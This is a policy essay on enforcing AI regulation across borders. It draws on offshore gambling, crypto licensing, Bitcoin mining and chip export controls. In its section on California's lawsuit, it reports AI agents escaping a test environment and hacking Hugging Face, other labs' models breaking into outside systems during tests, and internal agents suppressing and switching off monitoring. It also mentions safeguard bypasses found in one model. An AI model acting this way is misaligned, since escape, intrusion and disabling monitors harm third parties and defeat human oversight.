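California's SB 53 imposes only civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's fines for AI developers are much larger but not criminal either. A country that wanted to extradite a developer's managers would therefore have to create a crime and persuade likely host countries to create the same one.

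### Why years of delay matter more for AI

Binance pleaded guilty six years and four months after it launched. Over the same interval, a case against an AI developer that began when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would end in March 2029. By then the model that prompted the case would be obsolete, and the company would have trained many stronger ones.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Binance received less credit for cooperation because it was slow to hand over evidence, including recordings of meetings where executives discussed American law. Other governments could copy the EU's rule that a foreign AI developer must have a local representative who keeps its technical documents, and require the representative to keep incident records too. Prosecutors could then get the basic documents without waiting for a foreign government's help.

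A trial would take too long to stop a dangerous training run. To stop one in time, a government needs an emergency order like the ones proposed in the FRONTIER Act, with prosecution as the penalty for disobeying it. If the developer has moved its staff and computers abroad, the order works only if the host country cooperates or the government can command the developer's suppliers.

### California's case against OpenAI

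A state can start a case much faster when the developer is still at home, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI 118 days later in San Francisco, where the company is based.

Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community, because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also accuses it of misleading the public about safety. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a judge to order changes to the business and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out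 for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

The complaint covers how OpenAI trains, tests and uses models internally. It cites OpenAI's own October report that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. EU law may exempt some of this activity because it happens before a sale, but a nuisance claim does not require a sale. In principle, a state can bring one to prevent harm as well as to respond to it.

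A California court can order OpenAI's managers to appear, demand documents and punish the company if it ignores an order. If OpenAI had moved to Paris, California Attorney General Rob Bonta could probably still sue over harm in the state, but he would need French help to collect much of the evidence. Courts are often reluctant to enforce foreign orders about how a company must run its business, and they generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Malta has passed a law to shield its gambling firms from some foreign judgments.

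The speed of the filing may make the case look more promising than it is. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's office began investigating after the attack. It could start quickly partly because OpenAI had disclosed what happened, and a developer abroad might reveal less. The court has not decided whether unsafe AI development can be a public nuisance, and the case could take years. But a president can't end it with a pardon, which makes it less exposed to a change of policy in Washington than the crypto cases were.

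### Allies, retaliation and selective enforcement

Prosecuting a company based in an allied country can subject it to conflicting laws. Since 1996 the EU has forbidden European companies to obey certain American sanctions, and a French law restricts handing commercial documents to foreign authorities outside official channels. An AI developer in Paris might therefore break French law by giving its test records directly to an American prosecutor. The two governments can avoid this by investigating together or by agreeing in advance how to share evidence, but both approaches require the host government to want the case to succeed.

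A government may also retaliate against people who had nothing to do with the offence. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians nine days later and held them until September 2021, when Meng reached an agreement with prosecutors and went home. China denied a connection but released both men within hours of her departure. A small country that arrests an AI executive for a larger ally should expect similar pressure.

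Europe faces the same danger if the permissive host is the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country because of his role in regulating online platforms. European prosecutors who charged an American AI executive could not expect the United States to extradite the suspect, and they might face travel bans themselves.

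The complaint of selective enforcement is sometimes justified. The WTO found that the United States had not shown it treated foreign and American betting firms alike, and the crypto pardons suggest that political connections can affect who is punished. A government that prosecutes only foreign AI developers will appear to be protecting its own industry, especially if its domestic companies have had similar incidents. California can partly answer this complaint because it sued OpenAI, which is based in the state. But Anthropic, Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, so Bonta will have to explain why OpenAI's conduct was worse or bring more cases.

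## Getting host countries to raise their standards

A prosecutor who wants documents, money or a suspect from abroad usually needs help from the country where the firm is based. That country may prefer to protect the firm, because it collects the taxes and licence fees while most of the harm falls on people elsewhere. Host countries have nonetheless raised their standards when they needed something other countries could withhold. Curaçao rewrote its gambling law after the Netherlands attached reforms to pandemic loans, and Malta fixed its money-laundering controls within a year of an international warning. But Malta still shields its casinos from foreign court judgments, and some firms responded to stricter rules by moving to a third country.

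### Estonia's crypto licences

Estonia is the clearest case of a host whose low standards attracted firms. In 2017 it became the first EU country to license crypto companies, and agents who set up companies for foreigners began to sell the licence as a sign of EU approval. In *Tales from the Crypto*, Laine, Kund and colleagues (2023) counted 1,644 companies licensed over about six years, or one for every 800 residents. By mid-2021 nearly 55% of the world's crypto service providers had registered in Estonia, according to the country's financial intelligence unit.

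The law gave that unit few grounds for refusing a licence, and it repeatedly lost in court when it tried. Three agencies set up about 40% of the companies. Some directors and compliance officers knew almost nothing about the business. One unemployed plumber had been a director of 24 firms. When officials inspected Garantex, an exchange with offices in Moscow, they found it had not checked the identities of 90% of its customers.

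Estonia then tightened its rules, and more than 1,500 companies lost their licences, leaving only 78 by October 2023. Estonia lost little, since most of these companies had paid no taxes and employed nobody there. Many operators moved to Lithuania, which by then had more than 800 crypto companies, and the company behind the Coinsbit exchange moved to the Seychelles.

Laine and colleagues conclude that fixing the system in one country doesn't change much. Their numbers are also consistent with a milder view, because even if every Lithuanian company had come from Estonia, almost half of those that lost their Estonian licences must have closed or gone somewhere else. Still, the problem plainly spread from Estonia to Lithuania. MiCA, the EU crypto regulation described earlier, has since made that move less useful by setting the same requirements in both countries, though national regulators can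 still differ in how carefully they apply them.

### Malta's law against foreign judgments

Malta had much more to lose than Estonia. Gambling companies produced almost 12% of its gross value added in 2016, according to the IMF's *Malta's Good Bet* (2018), and that share grew by nine percentage points between 2004 and 2014. The companies and related businesses provided about 4.4% of full-time jobs.

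Many of these companies took bets from Austrians and Germans without a licence in either country. Courts there treated the gambling contracts as void, so players could demand their losses back. Lawyers estimated that about 50,000 such claims were under way in Germany and Austria in early 2025 (Pena, Schumann and Peigné, 2025, *EU citizens lose out as Malta regulatory ‘sledgehammer’ protects gambling giants*). One lawyer expected claims across Europe to reach €1 billion eventually.

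In June 2023 Malta added Article 56A, widely known as Bill 55, to its Gaming Act. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026) summarises how it works. A Maltese court must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if:

- the judgment upholds a claim against an operator with a Maltese licence;
- the claim rests on the service being illegal in another EU country; and
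- the service was legal under Maltese law.

By March 2025, Karim Weber, a lawyer in Vienna, had asked Maltese courts to enforce more than 200 rulings. The courts had not recognised any of them.

Malta's regulator, the Malta Gaming Authority, denies that this is a blanket ban. Its *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* argues that the law only restates an existing EU exception that lets a court refuse to recognise a judgment that conflicts with its country's public policy. Operators add that a Maltese licence entitles them to serve the whole EU.

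The operators' argument has fared badly. On 16 April 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a member state may prohibit online gambling services licensed in another member state, and that players may reclaim the money they lost on those services (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026)). A week later Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General who advises the court, called Article 56A "manifestly incompatible" with EU law. He reasoned that a court cannot reject another member state's judgment just because it thinks the other court misapplied EU law, and that a country cannot use public policy to spare an important industry the cost of losing in court.

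His opinion did not bind the judges, and the case gave them a reason not to decide. A company that finances players' lawsuits had paid a lawyer to assess Article 56A. She advised that the article clearly breached EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it. A Maltese court soon applied it, and the company sued her in Vienna.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the Austrian court's questions as inadmissible on 19 November 2026, because the lawyer's liability depended on whether her advice had been reasonable, and reasonable advice can turn out to be wrong (*Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24*, 2026). Felix Hohenthanner, an Austrian lawyer, said there had been rumours of a "made-up case" designed to get the question before the court (Goldsmith, *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question*, 2026).

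Halvorsen (2026) points out in *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* that the legality of Article 56A now depends on the European Commission. The Commission announced a letter of formal notice to Malta in its *June infringements package* (2025), and Malta had two months to reply. The Commission can follow such a letter with a formal opinion and then take the country to court. Seventeen months after the letter, no court had ruled on the Commission's complaint, and the law had protected Maltese operators for almost three and a half years.

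### Getting around the host

Players have had more success pursuing assets outside Malta. A man in Vienna lost €62,878 on the website of Mr Green, a Maltese operator, between 2017 and 2019. An Austrian court ordered a refund, but he received nothing, so he asked for an order freezing the company's accounts in Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden.

A freezing order requires a real risk that the debtor will put its money out of reach. The player pointed out that Mr Green had dropped its Austrian payment provider in 2021, after losing similar cases. On 21 May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a court may consider both that conduct and the existence of Malta's law (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-198/24*, 2026). The law is not enough by itself (Degiorgio, *Maltese Legislation Prohibiting The Enforcement Of Foreign Judgments Is A Relevant Factor*, 2026), so a player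 also needs evidence about the particular company. A freezing order doesn't pay anyone, but it stops the money from moving to Malta while the player tries to collect it.

Directors can be easier to hold liable than their companies. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta* (2025), a post by scholars of cross-border law, describes an Austrian player who sued the directors of a Maltese casino for his losses. The EU court ruled in January 2026 that players can generally rely on the law of their own country in such cases. A director who owns property in Austria has a personal reason to care about Austrian licensing rules, even if Malta's courts protect the company.

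EU membership also lets Malta delay some of other member states' laws. Member states must notify one another of certain draft laws, and in November 2026 Malta formally objected to Austria's planned gambling law. According to *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December* (Tupikova, 2026), the objection meant Austria could not adopt the law before 7 December.

### Curaçao's reform

Curaçao, a self-governing Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, used to leave most gambling licensing to private companies. Four companies held master licences and sold sub-licences to hundreds of online casinos, which the government barely supervised. Other countries got little from fining these casinos. Spain fined 77 companies for illegal gambling between 2021 and 2024, 75 of them based abroad, mostly in Curaçao. Pena and colleagues reported that the foreign companies owed €350 million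 and had paid none of it.

The Dutch government gained a way to insist on change in 2020, when the pandemic caused tourism to collapse and Curaçao needed loans. The Netherlands made its support conditional on a list of reforms, the *landspakket* or "country package", which included better supervision of gambling. Curaçao's regulator acknowledges in the Curaçao Chronicle's *1 Year of the LOK* (2025) that the new gambling law was introduced partly because of these commitments. The law took effect on 24 December 2024, about four years after the two governments agreed on the package.

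The law abolished master licences and placed every operator directly under a new public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority. By 17 December 2025, the regulator had granted 604 provisional licences and rejected 139 applications. That rejection rate of nearly one in five suggests that the new licence is not a formality. But the regulator had not yet checked many of the 604 against the law's full requirements. According to Mondaq, the law's transition period could last up to six months and be extended by another six. In July 2026, the island's press was still reporting a six-month extension for provisional licence holders.

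Apart from a local director, a casino does not have to employ any key staff on the island for the first four years. During that time, inspectors may find few people there who know how the business works, as happened in Estonia. The regulator and the government also share the licence fees, which had brought in about 40 million Caribbean guilders ($22 million) by the end of 2025. Both therefore lose money when the regulator turns a casino away.

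Higher fees have encouraged some operators to consider licences elsewhere. The Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao’s New Gaming Law Faces Competition as Some LATAM Operators Look Elsewhere* (2026) describes an industry analysis in which casinos aiming at Latin America were considering other offshore licences. One common alternative is Anjouan, an island in the Comoros that sells gambling licences more cheaply and asks less of applicants. It is unclear how many casinos have switched. One drawback of switching is that banks and game suppliers may trust the new licence less. But the Dutch government had no loan to Anjouan that it could make conditional on higher standards.

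### Grey-listing as a form of pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering, and experts from other countries review whether each government meets them. A country that has serious gaps and agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list". The FATF does not fine the country, but foreign banks and investors check its companies more closely or avoid them, which makes ordinary business slower and more expensive.

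Malta joined the grey list in June 2021 because of "serious deficiencies" and left a year later after completing an agreed plan (Counter Terror Business' *Financial Action Task Force*). Britain also put Malta on its own list of high-risk countries, which required British banks and other regulated firms to run extra checks on clients there.

The damage to Malta from its FATF greylisting is hard to measure. Vixio's *Malta To Be Removed From FATF Greylist, Say Reports* describes gambling and finance companies that found it harder to raise money and saw the listing as a reason to leave the island. Yet the rating agency Fitch kept Malta's credit rating at A+ and saw no material harm to the economy. Vixio also cites an IMF estimate that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed. The estimate comes from emerging and developing economies, so it may overstate the effect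 on Malta.

Whatever the cost of being on the FATF's grey list, the Maltese government acted quickly to get off it. But it fixed only what the reviewers had criticised. The Malta Gaming Authority (2023) notes that the FATF did not single out gambling supervision as needing improvement. A year after leaving the list, Malta passed Article 56A, which harms foreign players but has little to do with money laundering.

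### Why delay matters

Malta gave way within a year on money laundering but has not on foreign judgments. Much of the difference lies in who suffers while the dispute continues. While Malta was grey-listed, its companies had trouble with banks and investors until the government acted. In the EU's court proceedings, Malta keeps its law until it loses, while players wait for their money. Curaçao's position was closer to grey-listing because it needed the Dutch loans at once, but it then took years to deliver the reform.

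How much a host depends on the industry also matters. Estonia could discard most of its crypto companies with little economic harm, whereas Malta depends on gambling and faces competition for it. SBC News' *European Court of Justice shuts down Malta’s freedom of movement arguments* names Estonia and the United Arab Emirates as emerging rivals. A government that wants a host to change its rules should therefore apply pressure before the industry grows large, and should choose a measure that harms the host's interests from the first day.

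### What AI hosts depend on

A country that wants to host a frontier developer needs the electricity, chips and engineers to train a model. An island like Anjouan could register the company but could not supply these. The plausible hosts are larger or richer, and they depend on other countries in different ways.

| Possible host | What it needs from others | Who could use that need |
|---|---|---|
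| **UAE and Saudi Arabia** | American chips and cloud companies, dollar banking, military protection | The United States |
| **EU member states** | The EU's single market and courts, American chips and cloud companies | The Commission, other member states and the United States |
| **Singapore** | American chips, foreign investment, a good reputation with banks | The United States and large trading partners |
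| **United States** | Chips made in Taiwan, Dutch chipmaking machines, foreign customers | Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU, at great risk to themselves |

The Gulf states have already changed their behaviour to get chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had used Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. Under American pressure, it began to remove the equipment and sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 with the support of the American and Emirati governments.

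In May 2025 the UAE and the United States agreed on a plan for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, including safeguards against chips being diverted, and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

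These deals resemble the Dutch loans because the host wants something it cannot easily get elsewhere and will want more of it later. If the first shipment goes missing, the US government can refuse to send the next one. The UAE has also faced financial pressure before. The FATF put it on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after it had strengthened its controls on money laundering.

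However, the published terms concern Chinese access, theft and investment. They don't require a developer in Abu Dhabi to test its models for dangerous abilities or let inspectors see how it uses them internally. As with Malta and the FATF, the host can meet the conditions and change nothing else. The United States could add safety terms to future chip licences, building on the existing reporting duties. A European government that wanted such terms would have to persuade Washington first.

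The leverage may also shrink. If Chinese companies can offer enough good chips, a Gulf state that dislikes American conditions will have another supplier. And as investment makes AI a bigger part of the host's economy, a government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh may start to defend its developers as Malta defends its casinos.

Little of this would work if the United States were the host. It needs no aid and accepts no foreign court's authority over its AI laws. Other governments would mainly have to rely on controlling access to their own markets.

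### International standards and mutual recognition

An agreement among many countries could stop developers from moving to the next permissive host, as MiCA did for crypto firms inside the EU. In 2023 AI governance researcher Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government enforced a minimum standard on its own developers. Members would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or export chips and other AI inputs to them.

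The proposal borrows from the FATF and the bodies that audit countries' aviation and shipping rules. It deals directly with relocation, because a developer's new host would have to meet the standard or lose its supplies, and the host would bear the consequences of any delay. But the FATF's warnings matter because the countries with the biggest banks take them seriously. An AI standard would need similar support from the countries that control chips, above all the United States, and members would find it very hard to declare the United States itself uncertified. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a good safety test while the science of testing is still changing.

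Mutual recognition is a smaller step that two governments could take by themselves. Each would accept the other's evaluation of a model, so a developer would not have to repeat the same tests or give secret information to every regulator. CSIS found that current AI laws share a core of requirements, which makes mutual recognition easier. The government AI safety institutes that formed an international network in November 2024 have tested models together and compared methods, but they do not have to accept one another's results.

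The danger is that developers would go to the most lenient evaluator and demand that everyone else accept the result. Maltese casinos made the same kind of demand when they argued that a Maltese licence was valid across the EU.

Drug regulators take a more careful approach. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the American regulator first assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, finishing in 2019. AI regulators could similarly recognise a particular institute for particular tests, and withdraw recognition if its work got worse. They should also keep the right to test a model themselves. Recognition would need to expire sooner for AI than for drugs, because factory inspectors look for known faults in a fairly stable process, while a model may gain a dangerous ability that last year's tests did not cover.

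A small group of governments could begin with recognition, accepting one another's evaluations, because it is quicker to start. They could later add certification, making chip exports conditional on meeting the same standard, to reach countries that would never volunteer.

### When the host has better rules

A firm that moves does not always move to weaker oversight. The poker companies PokerStars and Full Tilt served the same customers from offshore islands, but the quality of each island's rules made a large difference to the players. PokerStars had its licence on the Isle of Man, which required gambling companies to protect players' money, and it could repay its American players when prosecutors closed its US business in 2011. Full Tilt had its licence from Alderney, another small British-linked island, whose regulator suspended the company only after the American indictments.

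An AI developer that moved from the United States to the EU would go from mostly voluntary federal arrangements to binding duties and large fines. European rules may also be more stable, and after the sudden American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, a company could reasonably prefer a law that takes years to amend. But EU rules are not completely stable either. In November 2025, only 15 months after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's duties.

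Rules that are stricter on paper may also miss the activity that matters most. If a developer moved from San Francisco to Paris, its duty under California's SB 53 to report on internal use might still apply, but California would find it harder to enforce, and the EU's AI Act might not require equivalent reports. A home government deciding whether to oppose a move should compare what each country could inspect and stop at each stage, from training to sale. It could then consent only if the new host agrees to replace any oversight that would otherwise be lost, such as reports on internal use.

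## Controlling chips, cloud computing and model weights

An AI developer that moves abroad can choose a country with weak rules, but it still has to buy or rent chips from the same few suppliers. Betting sites and crypto exchanges had no similar dependence because they could run on ordinary servers in any country. Governments that control the chip supply can therefore influence an AI developer during training and internal deployment, before it has any customers. So far, the United States has used this power mainly to keep chips out of China. A ban on chip sales doesn't require developers to test their models, so a government that wants safer AI has to attach conditions to the chips it allows to be sold or rented.

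### Where the chips come from and where they are

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. TSMC depends on machines that print tiny circuits onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. AI chips also need very fast memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one.

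The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The biggest data centres are hard to hide. As of November 2026, the largest is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

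Epoch AI finds AI data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements. The 86 sites listed in its *AI data centers* hold only about 44% of the world's AI compute. A regulator with the legal power to demand sales records could find more of it.

### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving this much hardware. Miners compete to earn new bitcoins by solving mathematical puzzles on specialised computers. Like AI training, mining needs a lot of equipment and electricity.

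China's share of bitcoin mining was falling well before the government acted. It dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated these shares from the records of four mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computers and share the earnings. The pools covered about 37% of the world's mining power.

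A falling share doesn't prove that machines left, because mining may have grown faster elsewhere. But the machines were clearly portable, since Chinese miners moved equipment south to Sichuan every year for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% within one season.

In June 2021 China ordered Bitcoin miners to stop. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) found that the world's mining power fell by 38% that month, and that by the end of August the United States had 35.4% of what remained, Kazakhstan 18.1% and Russia 11%. The total had almost recovered by 21 December and reached a new record in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Some of the recovery came from machines that owners had shipped out of China and some from new ones, but the two can't be distinguished in the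 data.

Kazakhstan struggled to keep its new crypto-mining industry. Power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted mining within months, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. A small country that attracts an AI developer could also run short of electricity.

Mining also continued in China. The country's measured share of the world's mining was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many had never stopped and had used VPNs to appear to be elsewhere. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), an industry estimate that uses a different method, still ranks China third in the third quarter of 2026, five years after the ban, with 12.2% of the world's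 mining.

### Why AI hardware is harder to move

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of a site** | From a few machines to a large warehouse | Up to about 1,000 MW |
| **Hardware cost** | A few thousand dollars for a typical machine | About $40,000 for a leading Nvidia chip |
| **Electricity use worldwide** | About 16,000 MW on average in 2024 | Tens of thousands of MW |
| **Connections between machines** | An ordinary internet connection is enough | Training needs very fast links between tens of thousands of chips |
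| **Main suppliers** | The largest maker has 82% of the market | Nvidia provides over 60% of compute, and TSMC makes most of the chips |
| **Governments with most control over supply** | China | The United States and a few allies |

A concentrated supply of hardware gives a government power over an industry only if the government restricts that supply. Mining hardware comes from even fewer companies than AI chips do. The three largest makers have more than 99% of the market, according to Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues in *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. The leading ones, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, are Chinese, according to Bitcoinist's *China's Bitcoin Mining Isn't Dead*. Beijing could have tried to stop them from selling abroad, but it wanted mining out of China and let the exports continue.

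The size of AI sites makes a larger difference. A crypto miner can put ten machines in a barn with its own generator and earn money the next day. A frontier developer needs a building with enough power, cooling and networking for tens of thousands of chips. Companies can now open the largest sites less than two years after starting with empty land. The 170 MW site that Huawei runs in Horinger, China, cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

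Developers might shorten the wait by taking over crypto-mining sites, which already have land and a large power supply. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. A country with many mining sites could therefore host relocating developers sooner than its current AI capacity suggests, but the developers would still need chips.

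### The controls in December 2026

| Measure | Legal status in the United States | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Export licences for chips** | In force, with the strictest rules for China | Exporters and resellers |
| **Rules on foreign-made chips** | In force for China; enforcement elsewhere is less certain | Foreign manufacturers that use American technology |
| **Customer checks by cloud firms** | No general duty, but some providers must in effect find out where large customers have their headquarters | Cloud companies |
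| **Limits on remote use** | In force since 19 November for customers from Macau and countries under an American arms embargo | Data centres that rent out large amounts of compute |
| **Location verification** | A bill before Congress | Companies that sell or export advanced chips |
| **Controls on model weights** | No standing export category since 19 November; the Commerce Department can still order a licence by letter | The company that receives the letter |

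The American licensing system dates from October 2022, and officials at first refused almost all sales of the most powerful chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Officials review such sales case by case under a rule that followed, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

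Congress now wants firmer limits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders plan to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The last committee chair who needed to approve the plan did so on 3 December, but the bills are not yet law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia has increased interest in the bills.

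Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed an American licence for advanced chips even if their data centres are in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. This stops a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by opening a foreign branch. But a company that really moved its headquarters and parent company, as Manus tried to do, might fall outside the rule. The newer country-based licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries partly close that gap.

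Exporters have had trouble knowing which rules apply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had not formally repealed it by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. Governments that want companies to plan around a safety condition need to make clear whether it is in force.

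### How many chips got through

Smuggling is the best-documented failure of chip controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is the usual unit for comparing chips.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first added up the chips reported smuggled in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by how many chips each sold. The combined estimate has a wide range mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. If they detect 80% of it, the total is not much higher than the known cases suggest, but if they detect 10%, it is many times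 higher.

The largest known case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. Trade statistics also suggest that servers are reaching China unrecorded. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of cases in which the government had relied on companies' own compliance programmes to catch such sales.

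The central estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of all the AI compute in China but only 3% of the world's. Losing only 3% of the market would be a very good result for a gambling regulator, but in AI that 3% was about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The smuggled chips went to many different buyers, so they didn't create a single rival of that size. But a relocated developer with a rich backer would need only a small leak from the world's supply to become one.

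Rules on foreign-made chips have also failed to keep some chips out of China. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan needs an American licence before it goes to a Chinese customer if American software helped to design it, as the Compute Law Blog explains. Yet Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. A factory may not know who is really behind an order. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a group that investigates illicit trade, lists foreign factories' customer screening among the remaining gaps.

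### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to do this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a newsletter from May 2026, says there was no cap on how many chips they could rent, even the most advanced ones. It also says that cloud companies do not publish how much Chinese customers rent or, as far as its author knows, report it to the government.

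The November rule now limits some of this business, and to follow it a provider must find out where its large customers are headquartered. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for going further, with identity checks like those at banks. Crypto exchanges also check identities, but Binance's staff encouraged large American customers to pose as foreigners. A cloud company that wants a customer's money may likewise avoid asking who owns it.

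Still, regulators have more control over chips that are rented out than over chips that are sold. A cloud company can end its service on the day a regulator orders it to, whereas nobody can easily take back a chip after selling it. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but the exceptions include Google and SpaceX, which own large data centres.

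Cloud companies also have reasons to protect their customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If they cut off a developer they had invested in, they would lose revenue and the value of their stake in it. A law should therefore specify when a provider must act, rather than leave the decision to the provider.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Congress has considered adding to the defence bill, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. The options are inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

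The signal method can work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. This is more reliable than the Cambridge mining data, which depended on internet addresses that a VPN can disguise. A slow answer is less informative because it could mean either that the chip is far away or that the connection is poor.

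The semiconductor industry's main American association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Chip tracking has no large-scale track record yet. Even if it works, it would show that a chip is in Abu Dhabi, for example, but not what the developer is training there.

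### Model weights and the Mythos order

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, discussed above, is the most important test so far of controls on a model rather than on hardware. It restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

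Accounts of the reason for the order differ. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the government never explained the order, even to Anthropic. Both could be true if officials told reporters more than they put in their letter. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the restrictions after reviewing its security concerns and working with the company.

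If the safeguards were the reason, the government used export law much like a safety rule, keeping a model off the market until officials were satisfied. But it was a poor safety rule. The department published no standard that the models had failed or later met, so other developers could not learn what to fix. The legal restriction also applied only to foreigners, although an American who got past the safeguards could do just as much damage.

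Controls on weights, like website blocks, can do little about copies already abroad. A foreign developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers without obtaining its weights.

### Four objections to relying on chips

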